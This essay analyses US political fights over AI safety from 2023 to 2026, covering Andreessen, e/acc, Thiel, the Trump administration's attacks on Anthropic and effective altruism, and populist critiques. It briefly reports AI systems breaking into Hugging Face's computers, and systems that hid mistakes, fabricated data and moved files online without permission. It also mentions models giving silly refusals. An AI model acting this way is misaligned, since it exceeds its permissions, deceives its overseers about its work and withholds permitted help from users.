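Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He had joined e/acc's live discussions on Twitter, and on 16 October 2023, two weeks before President Biden signed his order on AI, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). It named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints" and opened with "We are being lied to", which Fortune (2023) called "ur-populist words". Andreessen argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that growth is the source of everything good, and that AI could prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He concluded that slowing AI would cost lives, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

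With that phrase, Andreessen blamed cautious people for the death of everyone a delayed system might have saved, which helps make his opponents look like villains. He had no equivalent phrase for the people a rushed system might kill.

Near the end, he listed his enemies. He wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" had worked against technology and life for sixty years under various names, and he gave twelve. They included "existential risk", the term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, as well as "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "de-growth". Another was "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies, which Republican officials in several states were already campaigning against in 2023.

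A list like this can change a reader's mind about AI safety without any argument about AI. Suppose a reader believes that ESG lets fund managers impose left-wing politics on companies, and has never thought about whether a model could escape human control. If he accepts that existential risk is another name for the same campaign, he can dismiss it without considering the risk itself, and blame the people Andreessen described as unelected experts "playing God with everyone else's lives". The list also included "trust and safety", meaning content moderation, so a reader angry about censorship could come to distrust AI safety in the same way.

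The items on the list have much less in common than it implies. Supporters of de-growth want a smaller economy, while someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI may want cheap nuclear power, faster drug development and a larger economy. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he also described those who held the ideas as suffering from "resentment, bitterness, and rage". In his essay that June, he had at least distinguished sincere advocates, the "Baptists", from self-interested ones, the "bootleggers".

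Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that Andreessen's own firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed many people in trust and safety. It suggested he had put the terms in quotation marks because he thought people had taken decent ideas too far. That reading is generous, since the manifesto did not say how far was too far. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the manifesto with texts from two other groups and found that Andreessen treated concerns about inequality, ethics and precaution as irrational or ideological, often by associating critics with Luddites or communists.

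### Open weights and "come and take it"

Open-weight models became a concrete point of dispute between the two camps. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Some safety advocates therefore wanted to restrict the release of the most capable models. Accelerationists saw open weights as the best protection against central control, because anyone with a copy can run the model without permission from a company or an official. Proposals to restrict open weights seemed to confirm what e/acc had said about gatekeepers.

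One observer with friends in both camps has argued that the belief that safety means central control was perhaps the biggest reason e/acc grew from a group of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. Some supporters made flags reading "come and take it", referring to their GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The slogan comes from the Texas Revolution, when settlers in Gonzales refused to hand over a cannon to Mexican troops in 1835, and gun-rights supporters later redrew the flag with a rifle. Americans recognise it at once as defiance of a government that wants to take their property. The same observer knew libertarians who disliked internet memes but moved towards the accelerationists in opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

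It is safest to say that the open-weights dispute helped e/acc find allies, because the evidence that it created the movement is mostly personal impressions. Some doubt that the dispute mattered so much, since people who want AI as fast as possible would have fought any regulation. That is probably true of e/acc's founders, who were complaining about gatekeepers in 2022. But the movement also needed recruits, and many people in Silicon Valley had favoured innovation for years without organising around AI.

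Safety advocates could instead have left open models out of their proposals. Those who expected the danger to come from the largest laboratories would have given up little by doing so, but it would have been harder for those who feared that a small group would use a downloaded model to make a weapon. Meta was the leading supplier of open weights in 2024, so this was not simply a fight between hobbyists and large companies.

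### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, expressed the fear of central control in religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Christian tradition. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) drew on recordings of the lectures, as did the *Washington Post* report summarised in AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025).

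Thiel argued that frightened people will accept almost any authority that promises to protect them. He expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In his view, only a world government could reliably stop a dangerous technology everywhere, and nobody could escape such a government. He said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He applied the phrase "legionnaires of the Antichrist" to the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gizmodo reported that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky.

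Much of this is an old libertarian argument that governments use emergencies to grow, and Reason called the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Thiel also complained about tax treaties and financial surveillance, and he thought the United States might become the centre of either a world state or the resistance to one. But he overstated what his opponents want. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, not all science.

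Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, then returned to the theme in an essay with Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, noted that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who would regulate Thiel's investments, and objected that the theory leaves no form of AI regulation open to good-faith discussion. Thiel apparently regards the legionnaires as naive, not wicked, but supporters of regulation will still find it hard to negotiate details such as a reporting threshold with someone who thinks they are helping the Antichrist. He also tied AI safety to climate activism by pairing Yudkowsky with Thunberg, much as Andreessen had tied it to sustainability.

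### Which proposals centralise power

Accelerationists are right about some safety proposals and wrong about others. The difference depends on who can stop a developer, and when.

| Proposal | Power it gives officials | Who could still build advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | None in advance; courts act after harm | Anyone willing to bear the risk |
| Reporting and test results for the largest models | Information, but no veto | Anyone who reports |
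| Licences for the most capable models | Refusing or withdrawing permission | Approved developers |
| Limits on releasing weights | Blocking a release | Anyone, but users would depend on the developer |
| An international halt | Stopping development in many countries | Nobody, if it works |

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have centralised power, since an agency could have decided which companies built the most capable systems. Under Biden's order, the government mostly sought information. An accelerationist could reply that a government that starts by collecting reports may later demand a veto. That is possible, but the government would need new legal authority for a veto, and opponents could fight it at the time.

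The fear of central control fits best with the proposals of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI wants countries to coordinate to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and that an "off switch" recurs in its proposals. They also criticised prominent writers on existential risk for preferring governance by experts to wider democratic debate. A halt would require inspectors with power over large computing centres in many countries. It would also bind the laboratories and governments that accelerationists distrust, so it would not hand them the technology. Countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons without forming a world government, although chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium.

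### Power in private hands

Some accelerationists worry about the power of AI companies. Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, largely through open source. He also wants laboratories and the state to remain separate, and he accused Anthropic of being obsessed with a "singleton", a single AI more powerful than all others. Andreessen counted "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" among his enemies, along with socialism, but he thought markets prevent monopolies.

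By late 2025 Andreessen believed the question was nearly settled. He called AI "hyperdemocratizing" because it had about 600 million users and would soon have billions. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* replied that widespread use would itself make the owners powerful. If people rely on a chatbot for advice, whoever controls it could quietly influence what they buy or how they vote. The number of users also does not show how many companies they can choose between. This reply is correct, because the worry was about who controls AI and Andreessen had only counted its users.

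Open weights are a better answer, since a user with her own copy does not depend on the owner's goodwill. But she is still limited to whatever model a company chose to release, and she may need expensive hardware to run it. Open weights also spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to address both problems through "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, an interview about how to regulate AI when you fear government, he contrasts island powers, which tend to value freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He concludes that technology that makes defence easier also makes freedom easier to keep.

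Buterin and Verdon debated in April 2026. The summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes e/acc as pushing progress as fast as possible and d/acc as moving more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Buterin shares the accelerationists' main fear, concentrated power, but also thinks that AI itself might be dangerous.

### Accelerationism in 2026

By then the e/acc label was much less common on X (formerly Twitter) than in 2024. Part of the reason may be that its supporters had got what they wanted. In late 2025 Nonzero described Washington's AI policy as run by accelerationists, and a movement built on rebellion has less to do when its allies are in government. AI had also become an ordinary part of work, so enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart.

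Having allies in government also tested the movement's principles. When the Trump administration restricted some of Anthropic's models in 2026, it used the kind of central power over AI that e/acc had warned about since its first week. Verdon told Manifold that the developers "kind of did this to themselves" by training a model for cybersecurity. He may have been right about the training, but his theory was that officials understand too little to make such decisions well for any developer.

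He had also become more willing to talk to the other side. He gave that interview in Berkeley, at a conference full of people he calls doomers, and said he hoped for a synthesis of the two views.

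## The Trump administration's case against AI safety

Libertarians and accelerationists had argued against AI safety mostly as writers and investors. From January 2025, people who shared many of their views ran the federal government. These officials kept claiming that safety rules protect large companies, and over the next two years they added arguments about censorship, China, the military and effective altruism.

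Donald Trump initially expressed concern about AI, calling it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in February 2024, according to *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024) by Third Way, a centre-left think tank. Third Way thought Trump's views on AI were still unformed but his running mate, JD Vance, had definite ones.

### Vance and the "massive incumbent"

Vance was a venture capitalist before he entered the Senate. He worked for one of Peter Thiel's firms, and Marc Andreessen later invested in the firm Vance founded. On 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him, Vance made the little tech argument at a Senate hearing on privacy and AI. He agreed that there was a real concern about chatbots helping predators reach children, but he worried that such concerns were being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".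 He said the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to talk about "terrible safety dangers", and he thought laws passed under pressure from those companies would benefit them and not consumers.

This was a fairly mild charge, consistent with his earlier call to break up Google. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican who spoke next, went much further. He described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies, and said he feared that Biden's AI policy was "a backdoor attempt to use regulators to silence their political opponents". His example was a Federal Communications Commission plan for AI in political advertising, which did not concern dangerous models. Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Senate Hearing on Protecting Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, also shows that Republicans still disagreed among themselves. John Thune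 of South Dakota promoted a bipartisan bill that would set "basic safety and security guardrails" for the riskiest uses of AI without requiring a licence.

Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president on 11 February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris, part of a series that Britain had started in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, and added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also advised other governments to share the suspicion he had expressed in 2024. "When a massive incumbent comes to us asking for safety regulations", he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit their people or the incumbent.

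The new element in Paris was censorship. Vance warned that "massive players" might use AI "to censor or control users' thoughts". Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* quotes his complaint that European law made American companies spend their time "policing so called misinformation", and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* reports his promise that American AI would be "free from ideological bias". In lmmx's (2025) *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, his warning about incumbents comes between the remark about controlling thoughts and a complaint about image generators that had shown George Washington as black. A listener could easily conclude that the companies asking for safety rules also wanted to control what people think, though Vance offered no argument for that connection.

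He was more careful elsewhere in the speech, where he distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government dislikes. He did not make a similar distinction between testing whether a model will help someone build weapons and deciding which opinions it may express. Near the end he said that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but this drew much less attention than the line about hand-wringing.

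In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who follows AI closely and fears that it could kill everyone, replied that Vance had the facts backwards. He wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all opposed the relevant regulations, in private even more than in public. Readers cannot check what companies say in private, but Sam Altman's conduct in Paris supports Mowshowitz's claim. Vance's warning fit Altman better in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Less than two years later, while attending the same summit as Vance, Altman told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more".

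More than sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States refused. The text called for AI to be "inclusive" and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity, and Mowshowitz thought this language was why the United States didn't sign. Anyone who took the declaration to represent AI safety would have thought safety was a branch of diversity policy. Some of the safety advocates whom the administration was accusing of hand-wringing were also glad that it refused. The commentator Daniel Eth said he was proud of the United States and Britain for not signing, because the declaration ignored weapons and loss of control in favour of "vague rhetoric".

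A few months later Vance told a Bitcoin conference that people often call cryptocurrency a right-leaning technology and AI "a left-leaning or a communist technology". According to eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist*, he admitted that this might be too simple but saw some truth in it, because very smart left-wing people in technology seemed drawn to AI. Thiel had made a similar remark in 2018. Vance's comment applied to everyone who builds AI, whether or not they worry about its risks, and it gave a conservative audience a reason to judge the field by the politics of the people in it.

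### The "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "an existential threat to reliable AI", almost the same words safety advocates use about human extinction.

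The order gives three examples. An image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so would prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The requirements of Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" are narrower than its title suggests. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and indicate when an answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its evaluations or the standing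 instructions it gives the model. If it breaks its contract and fails to fix the problem, it must pay for the system's removal. Officials can make exceptions for national security systems. Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" that companies sell outside the government.

The order does not mention loss of control or biological weapons. It became part of the argument over AI safety because companies use the same process to shape many kinds of chatbot behaviour, and often describe all of it as safety work. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts its behaviour with instructions and with examples that people or other models have rated. During this adjustment the model learns to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, as well as which jokes to decline and how to vary the people in its pictures.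 A user who has received a silly or one-sided refusal can fairly wonder what else the company has put into the model, but the refusal does not show whether the model could help someone make nerve gas.

The order's examples also support the safety advocates more than Trump probably intended. The developer of the image generator presumably wanted some variety in pictures of doctors or students, but it trained the model towards a rough version of that goal and got absurd results such as black Vikings. Researchers who worry about alignment fear the same kind of error in much more powerful systems. A model that ranks a rule of politeness above preventing nuclear war also illustrates the problem. Trump blamed the developers' ideology, and he may have been right about their politics, but a conservative developer would use the same unreliable methods.

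President Biden's 2023 order had put equity and weapons testing under a single title, and some conservatives feared it would lead to government control of speech. Trump's order itself sets a government standard for what chatbots say, but only for those the government buys. The option to disclose also makes it fairly mild. Companies that wanted federal contracts now had to consider whether officials would find their models neutral.

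### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

Until October 2025, the administration had mostly directed this charge at incumbents in general. That month David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, directed it at a single company.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* the day before (Clark, 2025). It discussed signs of "situational awareness", meaning a model's recognition of its own circumstances. These signs worried Clark because they came from something complex inside the system "which we can neither fully explain or predict", and he called this "inherently very scary". He did not claim that such a model is conscious, and said his argument did not require it to be.

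On 14 October, Sacks responded to a post by Clark by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Vance had advised leaders to ask who benefits from a proposed rule, and Sacks said he already knew. He treated Clark's public statement of fear as part of a business plan, and by that reasoning any fear an Anthropic employee later expressed would be further evidence of the plan.

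Sacks was right that Anthropic had influenced state policy. It had opposed a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, and it was the only major laboratory to support SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to be more open about safety. But the lack of support from other major laboratories counts against the cartel theory. If the law protected large laboratories from start-ups, OpenAI, Google and Meta would also have had a reason to support it.

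Clark's essay had already addressed the question of motive by explaining why he was afraid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later, on 21 October. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quoted his complaint about a "recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's positions. He spent much of the reply arguing that Anthropic was not an enemy. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said he strongly agreed with Vance that the country should maximise uses of AI that help people, such as medical research, while minimising harmful ones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that he claimed to agree with the administration on "key areas of AI policy" and had praised some of its executive orders. According to The Decoder, he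 also said that Anthropic hired experts from both parties and did no business with firms linked to the Chinese state.

This was a sensible reply for a company that wanted to keep working with the government, but the argument had moved far from the danger itself. A week after Clark said that nobody could fully explain these systems, his chief executive was defending the company's patriotism.

By then the dispute was openly partisan. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". When Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks against President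 Trump". Elon Musk endorsed that reply in one word. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also recalled that Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, pointing out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. He said the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

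David Sacks was still alleging regulatory capture in August 2026, when he said Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something like a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also covered another critic's complaint that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres. That complaint is about the warnings' effects, so it could be correct even if every warning were sincere.

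### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 was over how the department could use the company's models, not over regulation. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

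Hegseth made effective altruism central to the administration's case. He accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Sacks had described Anthropic as seeking profit through regulation, but Hegseth presented it as disloyal because of its beliefs.

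The department had a reasonable argument that elected officials, not Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance. Commanders who rely on a system also need to know that its supplier won't withdraw it during an operation. But a private company may refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and the department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. The supply-chain label went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

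Capture theory doesn't explain any of this, because Anthropic was risking a large customer to keep two limits on its own product and was not asking the government to impose those limits on anyone else. An investor who thought the company's safety talk was purely commercial would have expected it to sign.

### September 2026

The loudest attacks came in a single month, after events that had made the warnings about AI harder to ignore. In July, OpenAI's systems broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic,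 put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

Regulatory capture does not easily explain Coxon's resignation, because someone who wants to help a company win a market does not usually quit and call the company irresponsible.

Amodei then proposed a coordinated global slowdown, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported. Some reports called it a pause, which sounds like a complete stop and is easier to attack.

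Trump answered on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears about AI to his impeachments and to "Russiagate", his term for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. The comparison is an unusually clear example of an elite cue, because it let supporters who already had firm opinions about the Russia investigation form one about AI risk without learning anything about AI.

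Within a day, a Defense Department account had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a promise that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology", which he found "pretty dystopian", was behind the calls for AI safety. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said the rules of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" would handicap the United States against its competitors. Scribner collected these statements the next day.

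Trump and his officials were making two incompatible charges. Someone who spreads a hoax knows the story is false, while someone with a deep-rooted ideology believes it. In Bruce Yandle's terms, Sacks had begun by calling safety advocates bootleggers, and the Pentagon was now calling them Baptists. Different people in the movement could fit each description, but evidence of sincere belief weakens the claim that the whole thing is a hoax.

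Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded, made the fullest version of the ideological charge in The Free Press on 14 September. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and said its supporters were trying to "restrict your access to the most important technology of the 21st century". He objected to the philosophy itself, arguing that if every being's welfare counts equally, effective altruists see no reason to put their own country, species or children first, and end up treating the welfare of shrimp as urgent. He compared them to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else obey.

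Sankar was right that a few overlapping fortunes fund much of this work, and that the people involved think they understand something most others don't. The comparison with Lenin fails because his party seized power by force and banned its rivals, while safety groups publish reports and ask legislators to pass laws, which the legislators can refuse to do. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells software to the military and has its own interest in how governments use AI. That doesn't refute his argument, but he asked readers to consider who was behind the warnings, and they can reasonably consider his interests too.

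Four days later the campaign reached the conservative grass roots in a different form. *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, an article by George Rasley on the website Conservative HQ, attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rasley wrote that Amodei wanted METR to provide the guardrails for AI, and called its staff "globalists who believe in open borders, genderless pronouns" and effective altruism. He also cited a New York Post article on the close links between METR and Anthropic, which he saw as conflicts of interest.

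But Rasley did treat the danger as real. He opened with OpenAI's disclosure of six cases in which its systems hid mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the internet without permission, then described criminals and foreign states misusing AI. He said he would worry less about a model that had the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values. His complaint was about who would oversee AI, and someone who agreed with him could support strict oversight by people they trusted. His point about conflicts of interest is also good. An organisation that judges whether a company's models are safe should not depend on that company's money or friendship, whatever its staff's political views.

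Later that month, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that the adviser accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser wrongly placed Amodei among the founders of the movement, which grew out of a giving pledge that two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, started in 2009. The memo's claims about family ties had more basis, because the husband of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, once led a foundation that funds AI safety. She has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology".

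The memo also listed abortion, veganism and legal rights for "digital minds", without connecting them directly to Dario Amodei. Advisers had discouraged a meeting between Amodei and the president months earlier because, one official told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

Not everyone on the right agreed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, thought the AI companies were the elite to fear. Some Democrats also criticized effective altruism, including a donor who had invested in an AI company and called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

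### The case without the insults

A supporter of the administration could make a serious argument without the talk of hoaxes and Leninists. It would start with China, which Sacks called the only other country with the talent and resources to "basically beat us in AI". A government that leads in AI may gain an advantage in weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, and it will influence which systems the rest of the world uses. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* warned that if regulation weakens Western companies, authoritarian governments will fill the gap. On this view, a country's caution does not make AI safer, because it lets a country that cares less about safety and much less about liberty take the lead.

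The argument from China is a good one against a long halt by the United States alone but a weak one against testing. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that delayed each American release by one month for testing would reduce the lead in released products to eight months and would barely affect the models that companies were still training. If American laboratories instead stopped for a year while Chinese ones carried on, the lead would disappear three months before the halt ended. Amodei's slowdown was supposed to be international, so the main difficulty would be checking whether China kept to it. He had also urged tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which suggests that he was not indifferent to which country wins.

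The administration's supporters can also ask who gave AI safety advocates their influence. Voters can remove a president or a senator, but not the head of a foundation, a non-profit evaluator or an AI laboratory. When a few donors pay for the research, the testing and the campaign for new laws, the people doing all three may overlook the same problems, and a young researcher may notice which conclusions attract grants. This can happen even when everyone is sincere and there is no conspiracy.

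Most voters never chose the philosophy either. Forlini cites a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32. Many of them believe that a person's welfare should count equally regardless of her nationality or even the century she is born in. But a government has special duties to its own citizens, and people who believe this can reasonably object to policies that depend on denying it.

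Few safety proposals depend on concern for future generations. A voter who cares only about Americans now alive still has reason to want to know whether a model could help someone start an epidemic in Ohio. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been just as alarming if no philosopher had written about future generations. The people calling for a slowdown in September 2026 also included Musk, who had sided with Sacks against Hoffman eleven months earlier and would be hard to describe as part of a left-wing lobby.

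The concern about unelected influence is the best part of the administration's case, but it also applies to AI companies, which its supporters usually don't mention. No voter gave these companies the power to decide by themselves what to build. Elected legislators who set public rules, with independent testers and a published list of who funds them, would reduce the influence of both donors and executives. The concern therefore supports this kind of oversight, since rejecting oversight altogether would leave the executives in charge.

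### Trump's change of tone

On 4 October, three weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced a government body to deal with AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A president could want such a group just to compete with China, so the announcement did not contradict what he had said about robots. But in making it, Trump accepted that superintelligence was a subject for the national security agencies, after some of his allies had spent September mocking people for talking about it.

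In early November Trump went further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He still made the argument about China but no longer claimed that there was nothing to guard against. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

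These remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or too light for any company to mind. It is unclear from them whether Trump would accept a law that made the largest developers test their models for help with biological weapons. His officials had already shown that they were willing to restrict particular models when they restricted Anthropic's earlier in the year, so the administration never opposed government power over AI as such. By late November, Trump's position was closer to Thune's in 2024 than to his own in September, except that Thune had written his guardrails into a bill.

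## The populist case that AI companies are the elite

By September 2026, some of President Trump's allies were telling voters that the AI elite to fear was a small circle of philosophers, donors and safety researchers. Other populists agree that unelected people are deciding the future of AI, but they mean the owners of AI companies. To them, safety means limiting what those owners can do.

Gage (2026) writes in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, that these populists ask who has power, while the other groups disagree about what AI is. A voter can therefore share the populists' view without having an opinion about superintelligence. If AI becomes as capable as its builders expect, a few owners will control an enormously powerful technology, but even if it doesn't, employers can still threaten to replace workers with it and households may still pay more for electricity.

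### Bannon and Hawley on work, children and dignity

Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, told Axios in May 2025 that hardly anyone was considering what AI would do to the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties need to begin a career. He also distrusts the billionaires who joined Trump's coalition in 2024, and calls the society they want "techno-feudalism", in which a few owners rule and everyone else depends on them. That October he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

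Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri made a more religious case at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He argued that transhumanism cannot coexist with the American belief in the worth of ordinary people, and that AI was making a rich elite stronger at the expense of working people. He had also chaired hearings where parents described how chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves.

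At the 2023 Senate hearing, Hawley preferred lawsuits to a new agency because he expected the industry to control its regulator. By late 2025 he wanted both. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to government tests before release, including tests for loss of control. They also introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children, and Hawley backed another to make it easier to sue AI companies. A person who worries about regulatory capture can evidently still support oversight if people can also sue when the regulator fails.

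### The failed alliance of tech and traditionalists

Some religious conservatives had welcomed the technology billionaires. First Things' *A New Fusionism* described the billionaires' alliance with Trump's voters as remarkable and both groups as hostile to the liberal establishment. But the magazine's editor, R. R. Reno, saw a drawback in working with people who believe in overcoming matter through technology, according to Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* (2025).

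By June 2026, Ehrett (2026) had declared the partnership over in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. The essay looks back to a February 2025 talk by Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Boyle offered conservative families a bargain in which technology would make it easier to work from home and give every child a patient AI tutor. She thought families and technology companies shared an opponent, the state.

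Ehrett thinks the two sides were bound to fall out because they disagree about what a person is. He borrows the economist Thomas Sowell's idea of a "constrained vision", in which human beings have limited bodies and lives and grow up in a particular family, place and tradition. These limits help show what technology is for. AI's promoters tend to treat limits as problems to remove, asking, for example, why anyone should spend years learning a skill that a machine can supply at once. Conservatives could ignore the disagreement while Silicon Valley was promoting virtual worlds and cryptocurrency, which didn't change society much, but they could not ignore it with AI.

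Ehrett describes a prominent investor who promised that AI would bring a flood of small businesses. Ehrett followed him into the hallway to ask what kind. The investor hesitated, then said AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett imagines a single mother of three who loses her call-centre job. She can't wait for a universal basic income that might arrive around 2040, and she needs work for its dignity as well as its pay.

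He is also suspicious of the argument about competing with China. The race to the moon had a finish line, but officials who speak of winning the AI race rarely explain what would count as winning, so they can use the phrase to justify endless spending. This is a fair complaint about the slogan, though a country can care about staying ahead of a rival in cyberattacks without setting an end date.

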